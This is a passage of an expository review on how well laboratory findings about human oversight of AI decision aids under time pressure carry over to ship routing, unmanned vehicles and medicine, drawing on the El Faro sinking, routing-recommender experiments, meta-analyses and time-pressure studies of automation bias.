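# Human oversight of AI decision support under time pressure: how far laboratory findings carry over to ships, unmanned aircraft and medicine

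## The overseer's task and what it means for a finding to carry over

In human oversight of decision support, a person checks what software recommends and can change or stop what follows from it. The software, called a *decision aid*, suggests an option, such as a route, a vehicle to send or a diagnosis, which the person may accept or reject. Some decision aids apply fixed rules and others use AI. Psychologists and engineers studied the overseer's role in aviation and nuclear power long before present-day AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) attribute the renewed interest partly to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from simulated tasks in which nobody gets hurt. How far that evidence holds on a ship's bridge, at the controls of an unmanned aircraft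 or in an emergency department depends partly on what "holds" means.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose an officer has the night watch on a cargo ship with a storm ahead, and routing software recommends turning south in forty minutes. The officer has to notice the recommendation and understand the assumptions about the storm it rests on. The officer then checks it against other information, such as a fresh forecast from another source. This step is called *verification*. Finally, the officer accepts or rejects the recommendation and acts, early enough for the ship to get clear of the storm. The *time budget* compares the time available before the decision takes effect with the time needed to notice, check and act. If those steps take thirty minutes, the officer has ten to spare. If the fresh forecast won't arrive for an hour, it comes too late to check the recommendation, and the officer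 can only guess how far to trust the software.

Gaube and colleagues describe the same work as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They add that the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and that some intervention must still be feasible. These conditions are easy to forget when the task is just pressing a button.

Those conditions mattered on the US cargo ship El Faro, which sailed from Florida for Puerto Rico in September 2015 as Hurricane Joaquin approached. The captain relied mainly on the Bon Voyage System, a program that Marine Link's *AWT Updates Voyage Optimization Software* (2013) described as helping captains find safer and more fuel-efficient routes. *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's digest of its accident report, gives the sequence of events. The program's storm data were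 typically six hours old on delivery, and older by the time the captain downloaded them. A satellite terminal on the bridge received official advisories with little delay. At 01:20 on 1 October the second mate, who had heard on the radio that the hurricane was strengthening, called the captain and proposed a more southerly course from 02:00. The captain told her to keep to the plan. At 04:45 he downloaded a file with storm data nearly twelve hours old, and less than two minutes later the terminal received a current advisory. Soon after 06:00 the ship lost propulsion, and all 33 people aboard died.

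The captain chose the fatal route himself, based on the software's picture of the storm, and the NTSB did not report that the software had proposed the route. The officers first failed to understand the software's limits. According to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*, the Coast Guard concluded that they did not know the program's data lagged. They also failed to verify the data, although they had the means to do so on the bridge. The mates who doubted the route could propose a turn but could not order one. Fresher data would still have been imperfect, since the Coast Guard also found the official forecasts inaccurate.

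### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Every piece of advice is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Hit | Automation bias |
| **Operator rejects** | Disuse | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate* is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) also treat oversight as signal detection in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, but their signal is the system's error, so catching an error is a hit for them and a correct rejection in the table.

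The term *disuse* goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation in 1997, as *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recounts. *Automation bias* covers more than its cell in the table shows. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm. Errors of omission fit the table if the absence of an alarm counts as advice that all is well.

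*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured the benefits and harms of a computer aid in one experiment. Correct alerts reduced participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the aid failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no aid.

Whether oversight pays depends on how often the aid is right, which is its *reliability*. Write r for reliability, h for the hit rate and c for the correct rejection rate. Assume, for simplicity, that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right choice and rejecting right advice to a wrong one. The share of right decisions is then

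r × h + (1 − r) × c

Suppose an operator accepts 90% of right advice and rejects half of wrong advice. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, 78% of decisions are right, eight points better than accepting everything. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, 86% are right, four points worse than accepting everything, even though the operator behaves the same way in both cases. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports a general pattern that fits this example, in which a person and an aid together perform somewhere between the person alone and the aid alone.

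At 90% reliability, this operator still does more good than harm if following wrong advice is more than 1.8 times as serious as discarding right advice. At 99% reliability, it has to be about 20 times as serious. The ratio may well be that high or higher in much operational work, but a score that counts every error equally doesn't reflect this difference.

The *degree of automation* is how much of the work of gathering information, choosing and acting the machine does. *Situation awareness* is the operator's knowledge of what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. For example, El Faro's captain wrongly believed at 04:09 that the ship was on the less dangerous side of the storm. *Transparency* means showing the operator what the aid took into account, how it reached its result and what it predicts will happen.

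In ship routing, control of unmanned vehicles and acute medicine, a trained person is responsible for the outcome, the information is incomplete, and a bad decision may be impossible to undo. The three fields differ in how much time that person has to decide. A merchant officer can revise a route over hours, although the last good moment to turn may be minutes away. A naval officer faces the same weather and possibly an opponent as well. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied operators who supervised a network of unmanned vehicles while the automation proposed new plans at increasing rates, so time spent checking one plan left less for the next. A doctor reading a head scan for bleeding may have minutes, while one performing a colonoscopy, where software draws a frame around suspect tissue on the live image,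 may have seconds.

### Four meanings of "it carries over"

A typical laboratory finding is that changing one thing, such as the time allowed, changes another, such as the correct rejection rate. Someone who says this finding carries over may mean that the direction holds (less time also lowers the rate in operation), that the size holds (it lowers the rate by as much), or that the cause holds (it lowers the rate for the same reason). If the finding compares two designs, the claim is that the better one in the laboratory is also the better one at work.

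Claiming that a finding's direction carries over is much weaker than claiming that its size does. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, explain this with a model from Falk and Heckman in which an outcome depends on all its causes, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N). For the size of X₁'s effect to carry over, the effect must be separable from the other causes and Y must change linearly with X₁. For the direction to carry over, Y need only keep moving the same way as X₁ rises, and the other causes must not reverse the relationship. Let X₁ be the seconds available and Y the share of wrong advice rejected. The size condition then requires each extra second to add the same amount to Y for a student with five seconds and a ship's master with fifty. This cannot hold indefinitely, because Y cannot exceed 100%. The direction condition only requires that extra time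 not make people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

Software that marks polyps during colonoscopy gives an example with numbers. The usual measure is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials in 2024, and according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* the share rose from 36.7% to 44.7% with the software. At a rural medical centre, *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* found a rise from 30.1% to 35.8% after the software arrived. The direction held. The size did not, at least for a hospital that had planned on eight more patients with a finding in every hundred and got fewer than six. (As a ratio the gain barely shrank, from 21% to 19%, so it matters which scale the claim uses. The rural study also compared before with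 after, and other things may have changed in between.) In five German-style outpatient practices

The randomised trial *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* found detection rates of 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without it. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so even the direction of the effect is in doubt in that setting.

Those comparisons were between clinics, but driving research has compared simulators with the road directly and has its own terms for the distinction. *Beyond Basics* explains that a simulator has absolute validity if drivers' measurements match those on the road, and relative validity if a factor such as alcohol has a similar influence in both. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* tested how dronabinol, an oral form of the active substance in cannabis, affected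 the time drivers took to respond when the car ahead changed speed. On placebo, they took 2.75 seconds on the road and 2.29 in the simulator. A 20 mg dose added 0.45 seconds on the road and 0.44 in the simulator, so the drug's effect was nearly identical even though the placebo times differed. A 10 mg dose added 0.95 seconds on the road and 0.12 in the simulator. That difference appears large, but the study found no statistically significant difference in the drug's effect between the two settings. Close agreement at one dose is weak evidence that the size of an effect carries over from simulator to road.

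Choosing a remedy requires knowing why someone accepted bad advice. Volunteers in a simulation may accept it because they run out of time. A ship's mate may go along with a bad route because the captain has refused to change it. The table records both as the same outcome, but extra time would help the volunteers and do little for the mate.

The ranking of two interfaces can reverse between settings even if people behave identically in both. Suppose the first interface gives a hit rate of 98% and a correct rejection rate of 30%, and the second makes people more sceptical, giving rates of 85% and 80%. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, people make about 78% of decisions correctly using the first interface and 84% using the second. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the figures are about 91% and 85%. A laboratory that used the less reliable aid would therefore recommend the wrong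 interface for the more reliable one, again counting all errors as equally serious.

### How much to expect from the laboratory

The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis came to this question from practical work. According to the Association for Psychological Science, during the Second World War he investigated B-17 bombers that were crashing on landing and noticed that the flaps and the landing gear had identical switches, side by side. In 1967 he argued that laboratory experiments are at best rough models of real situations. An experiment tests only a few of the variables that matter, and the others may interact with them to cancel or reverse the result. Variables change when researchers bring them into the laboratory. Tight control makes it possible to detect effects too small to matter in practice. Researchers tend to measure what is convenient, and they often present the task in an artificial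 way. He advised generalising with extreme caution.

His point about interactions is the most serious, because interactions can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. Kessler and Vesterlund are more hopeful. They note that Levitt and List, the economists whose criticism of laboratory experiments started much of the recent debate, themselves thought that qualitative findings would probably generalise. No general argument can settle how often the omitted factors are strong enough to reverse an effect. In oversight, a change as ordinary as the one from 70% to 90% reliability can do so.

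Keebler, Fincannon and Jentsch (2012) argue in *Examining External Validity Issues in Research with Human Operation of Unmanned Vehicles* that researchers should not assume the field is right whenever it disagrees with the laboratory. The difference may come from the specifics of the field setting as much as from a failure of the laboratory result to generalise, and field findings will not always generalise to future applications either. For example, if a trial with one aircraft, one crew and a poor radio link contradicts a simulator study, the link may be the reason, and the next aircraft may have a better one. Researchers can test whether the link is the reason by degrading it in the simulator.

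This is compatible with most of what Chapanis said. Researchers can accept his reasons not to presume that a result transfers and still agree with Keebler and colleagues that one contrary field result should not be treated as a refutation. By 1988 Chapanis had become more constructive. *Some Generalizations about Generalization* advises researchers to make a study as similar as possible to the application if they want to predict behaviour in that one application. If they want results that apply to many situations, it advises them to build variety into their studies and repeat them with changes.

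List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, treats laboratory and field results as complementary estimates of different quantities. He sorts the sources of difference into who takes part, the environment the researcher creates, and whether people know they are being studied. He also cites work by Holzmeister and colleagues, across 86 studies, in which effect sizes varied more with design and analysis than with population. When a laboratory finding does not carry over, this is some reason to examine the task before attributing the failure to the use of students as participants.

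For oversight, four differences between laboratory and operational work deserve the closest attention. The first is time. An experimenter sets a deadline, while an operator may have hours of quiet and then only a few minutes to complete every step. The second is how rare and unfamiliar errors are. A volunteer who sees the aid fail every few trials has a reason to check it and gets practice at checking, unlike an officer whose software has worked for a year. Third, operators differ from volunteers in training, habits and authority, any of which could change why errors happen as well as how often. Finally, errors differ in their consequences. A volunteer may lose the same point for rejecting good advice as for accepting bad advice, but on a ship a needless detour wastes some fuel, while missing a necessary one can lead to the loss of the ship.

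## How laboratory routing and recommender tasks work

The simplest way to study a decision like the night officer's is to keep the recommendation and the deadline and remove almost everything else. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) did this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, with a task in which participants chose an unmanned vehicle for a mission.

### The Recommender

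The participant sees a map with a search area and two unmanned vehicles, which may be aircraft, boats or ground vehicles. Each vehicle has scores for arrival time, how easily others could discover it and fuel use, and lower is better on all three. A separate window shows how much each score counts on this mission. A mission is easy when the weightings are 80%, 10% and 10%, because the participant only needs to compare the vehicles on one score, and hard when they are 45%, 45% and 10%. The map also has four symbols for environmental factors such as rain. One to three of them lie on a vehicle's path and change one of its scores, and the participant can ignore the rest.

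A decision aid called the Recommender analyses the same information. It labels the vehicle it recommends Plan A and the other Plan B. The participant has 25 seconds to pick one, and running out of time counts as a wrong answer. After every mission, the participant learns whether the Recommender was right and whether their own choice was.

Suppose fuel counts for 80%, the aircraft's fuel score is 40 and the boat's is 45, and rain on the aircraft's path adds 10. The boat is the right choice because its total is lower, 45 against 50. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, it recommends the aircraft. In total, 25% of its recommendations are wrong, always because it leaves out a factor, miscalculates one, or both. In a tenth of the missions where it recommends the right vehicle, it makes a similar mistake that is too small to change the answer, so participants can't simply choose Plan B whenever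 they spot an error.

The researchers compared two displays. The low-transparency display showed only how heavily the Recommender had weighted each score. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle it rated better on each score, and a bar chart showed which factors it had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each. In the rain example, the aircraft's bar would stand at 40 with no rain symbol above it, so a participant who compared the chart with the map could see the mistake.

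The 131 participants were undergraduates with an average age of 20, who received course credit and up to AUD$30 depending on performance. After a 20-minute presentation and 20 practice missions without the Recommender, each completed 100 missions with each display, in an order that varied between participants. The session took two hours. Sixty-seven participants, chosen at random, also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate.

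| | Low transparency | High transparency | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Perceived workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The fuller display helped participants accept good advice but barely helped them reject bad advice. They became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (d′, the usual signal detection measure of this, rose from 1.81 to 2.15), but also more inclined to agree with the Recommender whatever it proposed. They trusted it slightly more and found it slightly easier to use.

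With an aid that is right 75% of the time, these rates give about 83% correct decisions with the low-transparency display and 87% with the high-transparency one. In the practice missions, the same students chose correctly 83% of the time without an aid. With the low-transparency display, then, the Recommender saved them about two and a half seconds per mission but apparently made them no more accurate. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first and there were only 20, but more practice would probably have raised the unaided figure. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this properly in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by running a similar task with and without recommendations. Participants were faster and more accurate with recommendations.

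Participants who saw confidence labels had nearly the same overall hit and correct rejection rates as those who did not. They accepted more of both correct and incorrect advice when the Recommender was "highly confident", so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. By the same arithmetic, checking "somewhat confident" recommendations raised accuracy to 82%, from the 60% participants would have achieved by accepting them all. Checking "highly confident" ones lowered accuracy from 90% to 88%.

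The researchers expected a low-confidence label to prompt people to check the bar chart, making the fuller display more useful, but they found no sign of this. They also warn that confidence labels become a problem when the aid lacks information and is confidently wrong. In the experiment, the aid was confidently wrong no more often than the 10% error rate indicated by the label.

### A convoy and a fleet of trucks

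In the Recommender task, participants make one decision at a time and have nothing else to do. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory in which participants had several tasks at once. They supervised a convoy of three vehicles, their own and two unmanned ones, as it drove through a simulated city. Icons on a map warned of possible hazards ahead. A software agent called RoboLeader then suggested a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. A commander sent text messages saying whether the hazard was real or had cleared. Meanwhile, participants watched camera feeds for armed people and answered the commander's questions.

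Sixty participants, mostly students, completed each experiment, with 20 randomly assigned to each of three displays. One display gave no reason for RoboLeader's suggestions, another gave a reason (such as a possible roadside bomb), and the third gave a reason and how many hours old the information was. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, 12 right and six wrong. The map showed hazards only on the current route in the first experiment and on both routes in the second, where RoboLeader's reasons covered all of them.

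| RoboLeader's message | First experiment: hit rate | First experiment: correct rejection rate | Second experiment: hit rate | Second experiment: correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 93% | 46% | 69% | 83% |
| Reason | 91% | 81% | 68% | 85% |
| Reason and age of information | 94% | 56% | 74% | 75% |

In the first experiment, giving a reason cut the average number of wrong suggestions accepted from 3.25 out of six to 1.14. This large effect differs from the Recommender result, where more transparency did not change the correct rejection rate. Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think participants found it ambiguous because they hadn't been told how to use it. In the second experiment, the differences between the three displays in the number of wrong suggestions accepted were small enough to be due to chance.

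The instructions for the first experiment said that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original one, so a participant who thought about the convoy's safety rather than the score had no strong reason to reject it. The 46% therefore need not reflect blind trust in the machine. Wright and colleagues similarly note in their limitations that participants had little reason to turn down the suggested route when they had no information about it, and that the extra information in the second experiment gave them more reasons to do so.

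Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, let people revise a recommendation as well as judge it. They asked 247 online workers to assign delivery trucks to regions on a map to earn as much as possible. Long-haul trucks could cover three neighbouring regions and short-haul trucks two, and some deliveries needed refrigerated trucks or trucks for hazardous goods. Each participant did four maps, and on each a different software "bot" proposed a plan worth 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible score. Participants had no time limit.

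People did significantly better with the perfect bot than with the other three. They also trusted the worst bot less than the perfect one, so some of them evidently noticed that its plans were poor but couldn't fix them. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the bot's plan, starting from it and adjusting too little. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because nobody planned without a bot to show whether a bad plan made people do worse than they would have alone. People with the perfect bot could also get a perfect score by leaving its plan unchanged.

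Participants who said they knew a lot about route planning did worse than the others and trusted the bots more. Because they rated their own familiarity, this result is weak evidence about professional dispatchers.

### What these tasks do well

Random assignment is the most obvious strength of laboratory experiments. If a shipping company gave a new display to its best crews and their record improved, nobody could tell whether the display or the crews' skill was responsible. When an experiment randomly selects which of 60 people see RoboLeader's reasons, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much of the difference in results chance would explain.

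The experimenter also knows the right answer, which at sea is often impossible to know even afterwards. If a master takes the longer route and arrives safely, the shorter one may have been safe too. The Recommender task is designed so that every choice is either right or wrong, which lets the researchers calculate each person's hit rate and correct rejection rate.

Laboratory tasks can measure how often people reject wrong advice because the advice is often wrong. Each student received 50 wrong recommendations in an afternoon from a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. At 99% accuracy, there would have been two, and reaching 50 would have taken 25 times as many missions. Tatasciore and colleagues chose 75% partly for this reason. In the convoy experiments, each person received only six wrong suggestions, so a single decision changed that person's correct rejection rate by 17 percentage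 points.

Counting accepted errors separately from rejected good advice matters because one can fall while the other rises. Among convoy participants who received no reasons, the correct rejection rate rose from 46% in the first experiment to 83% in the second, which gave operators more information. But the hit rate fell from 93% to 69%, and the number of right decisions out of 18 fell from 14.1 to 13.2. A study that counted only accepted errors would have reported the extra information as a clear success. The information seems to have made participants more inclined to reject advice, whether good or bad.

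### What they leave out

In the Recommender task, everything needed to check a recommendation is on the same screen and is correct. Convoy participants likewise had all the information they needed to choose the route without RoboLeader. Participants in these tasks can verify a recommendation by looking carefully, without having to wait for a forecast, choose between conflicting sources or wonder whether the map is out of date. The closest exception was the age of RoboLeader's information, which was the part participants handled worst. An officer looking at six-hour-old storm data has the same problem, although training could at least cover what to do about it.

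These tasks also either lack competing work or keep it from interfering with decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that their task lacks the multitasking and complex information of real vehicle control. They suspect that this affected their results on confidence labels, since participants in earlier studies where graded alarms helped had a second task. With less time to check, people may depend more on a label that shows when checking is worthwhile. The convoy task did include other work, but the simulation paused once a participant had acknowledged a suggestion and resumed only after they decided, so they missed nothing on the cameras by thinking for another ten seconds. The simulation also paused at each decision in a separate Army experiment by Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015), *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, where the second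 task was unscored and served only to keep participants occupied. The Recommender task has a real deadline of 25 seconds, which Tatasciore and Loft have varied in related work, but participants never have to choose between checking a recommendation and doing something else.

The participants also work alone. The convoy's commander sends messages but can't be persuaded and doesn't overrule anyone, so experiments of this kind can't reproduce the second mate's position on El Faro. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in higher-fidelity studies, experts often supervise automation and step in when needed, rather than answer a series of separate proposals. They also say that making a whole work system more transparent can change who does what, with effects that a test of one display wouldn't detect.

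Laboratory participants also use the aid only briefly. Frame and colleagues found that trust in the bots declined over four maps, and that the link between a bot's quality and the participant's score weakened after the second map. Behaviour was still changing when the experiment stopped. Across the two convoy experiments, five people fell asleep during sessions of a few hours, and the researchers dismissed them. Dismissing them is reasonable if the aim is to compare displays, but it removes from the data one of the ways human oversight fails on a night watch.

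Participants have little at stake in these tasks. A student could lose part of an AUD$30 bonus in the Recommender task, and those who chose cash in the convoy experiments received $15 an hour however they performed. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a follow-up with 73 undergraduates and 150 vehicle missions, the screen showed the risk attached to each decision, but the bonus was still at most AUD$30. Frame and colleagues say professionals may be more motivated to do well whatever the quality of the aid. Tatasciore and colleagues say novices probably differ from experts in both skill and motivation.

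For one experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 72 psychology undergraduates spent about 45 minutes responding to turn recommendations on their own computers. Researchers use similar methods well beyond vehicle routing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or online workers. About a third simulated the AI's output instead of using a real AI. Simulation makes it easy to set the error rate, but it includes only the errors researchers thought of, such as a missing rain symbol.

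### The average across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that studies with different scoring could be combined. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27).

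The result depends heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface for different tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the advice is wrong. The Recommender students fit this pattern loosely. They were better than the aid in practice, and with the fuller display, they and the aid together did better than either alone.

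For oversight, the important comparison is with the AI alone, because it shows what the person's check contributes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, which hides the value of preventing rare but very serious errors. A negative number is therefore not by itself a reason to remove the person. Where law or ethics rules out full automation, they regard improvement over the person alone as the appropriate measure. They found signs of publication bias for that measure, so 0.64 may be too high. They also warn that the tasks and participants researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

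Later work has mostly strengthened the overall picture. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss relative to the better of the two disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, but *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger successor from the same group, found it again. People with AI did better than people alone across 1,955 effect sizes (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two across the 171 that allowed the comparison (g = −0.35). The estimates from 2024 and 2026 are too uncertain to show that the loss has grown. More than nine in ten of the newer results lack a measurement of the AI alone, so they can't show whether the person's involvement improved on it.

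Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, give a more hopeful reading of the 2024 analysis. They recorded what chance participants had to learn in the 74 papers it covered. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback. Where participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where participants received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and is compatible with no gain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so another difference between the studies may explain the result.

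If Berger and colleagues are right, the average laboratory result understates how well people use an aid when they can learn its weaknesses. Whether operators can learn them depends on the job. The Recommender students learned the right answer after each of 200 missions in two hours. A ship's officer may use routing software for years and almost never find out what would have happened on the other route, so the experiments without feedback are closer to the officer's job in that respect.

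## Time pressure

Students in the Recommender task had 25 seconds for each mission and took about 11 to reach a correct decision, so most had time to spare. Tatasciore and Loft compared that limit with a 12-second one in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*. With the shorter limit, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A display that showed more of the aid's reasoning improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter limit, perhaps because reading the reasoning also takes time.

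### Checking less and accepting more

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues explain in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* that people who are short of time may work faster, concentrate on the information that seems most important, or leave some of it out. Someone with a decision aid can also accept its recommendation without checking it. People who check less reject fewer good recommendations by mistake, which raises their hit rate, but they also catch fewer bad ones, which lowers their correct rejection rate.

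Time pressure can raise or lower an operator's overall accuracy, depending on how reliable the aid is. Suppose hurrying raises an operator's hit rate (accepting the aid's advice when it is right) by 5 percentage points and lowers the correct rejection rate (rejecting the advice when it is wrong) by 20. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the share of right decisions rises by 2.5 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20). With an aid that is right 70% of the time, it falls by 2.5 points. The gain and the loss cancel out when the aid is right 80% of the time.

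Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found this pattern in a simulated search for targets with an unmanned aircraft. Participants with less time depended more on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when reliability was low. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), Rice and Keller found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under pressure tended to comply and matched or beat it. The benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find, because people can find those quickly by themselves.

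Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could remedy the disuse of decision aids. This would be a poor way to arrange oversight, because an operator who matches the aid's accuracy by accepting every recommendation contributes nothing and will also accept the rare one that is dangerously wrong.

Less time can also make the check itself worse. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. They uncovered each image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they searched. For half the images, an aid with 85% reliability first indicated whether a weapon was present.

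Participants were right 90.4% of the time when they had ten seconds to answer and 83.7% when they had five. The hurried group moved across the images faster but, when there was no weapon, searched less of each one before stopping. Their miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher and their false alarm rate 4 points higher. The scoring may explain some of the misses, because the researchers counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon". The hurried group also did 4.8 points better when the weapon was in the part of the image where weapons usually appeared, while the group with ten seconds did equally well wherever it was. People under time pressure apparently look first where they expect a weapon, which makes them more likely to miss one elsewhere.

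### Where the experiments conflict

In the same luggage experiment, the hurried group did not depend more on the aid. *Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless says there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools. It uses this evidence to test a new measure of reliance, which should be higher when programmers have one hour for a task than when they have four. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, more accurately call the findings mixed.

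Researchers disagree about what the same experiments showed. Rieger and Manzey (2022) ran two luggage-screening experiments with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites this work to support the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as an example of reduced reliance. In the experiments, less time never improved overall performance, and the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. When the advice came after participants had inspected the image themselves, less time hurt only those working without an aid.

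One likely reason for the conflict is how accurate the aid is compared with the person. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey note that their participants did slightly better without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so they had little reason to depend on it. They add that earlier studies used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to follow the aid. The first explanation fits the participants given ten seconds better than those given five, who at 83.7% were slightly less accurate than the aid and could have relied on it more without losing accuracy on average.

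Comparing unfamiliar faces is harder, and the aid could help more. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs that disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants decided whether the photographs showed the same person, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. The advice improved their accuracy most after the two-second views. Even with the advice, they were less accurate than the system alone, and their accuracy fell whenever it was wrong. The findings about wrong advice depend on only six of the 78 pairs. An earlier version of the experiment with easier photographs produced the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

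The results also depend on when people see the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), 316 online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but workable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. With one point for the best medicine and half a point for a workable one, it scored 0.70 on average. Some participants saw one clock counting down the 20-minute session and another counting down 60 seconds for each alien. When the second clock reached zero, its digits turned red and it started counting into negative numbers, but nothing else happened.

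| | Average score: no clocks | Average score: clocks | Wrong or inferior advice followed: no clocks | Wrong or inferior advice followed: clocks | Seconds per alien: no clocks | Seconds per alien: clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – | 86 | 44 |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

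When people saw the AI's advice first, the clocks made them much more likely to follow it when it was wrong or inferior. When they had to answer before seeing the advice, the increase was smaller and less certain. The clocks also made the AI more useful, because people working alone did so much worse under them. Showing the advice first raised the average score by 0.11 without clocks and by 0.23 with them. An employer who looked only at average performance would correctly conclude that the aid helps most in a rush, but would miss that people had become worse at catching its mistakes.

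In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Overreliance was higher with the clocks, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, possibly because people who had worked with the clocks stayed fast after the clocks disappeared, which made the blocks without them an unfair comparison. If people form habits like this at work, a hectic morning could affect how carefully they check the AI's advice in a quiet afternoon, although an experiment with five-minute blocks is weak evidence for that.

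Swaroop and colleagues also describe work by Cao and colleagues, who separately shortened the time people had before their first answer and the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's advice. The first change did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and the second usually reduced it. Someone who already has an answer and no time to rethink it will tend to keep it. The effect of a deadline therefore depends partly on whether time runs out before or after the person has formed a view.

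### Professionals under a countdown

Most of these participants were novices. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathologists, residents and other pathology staff. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images, a clock counted down from ten seconds. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common type of DNA test.

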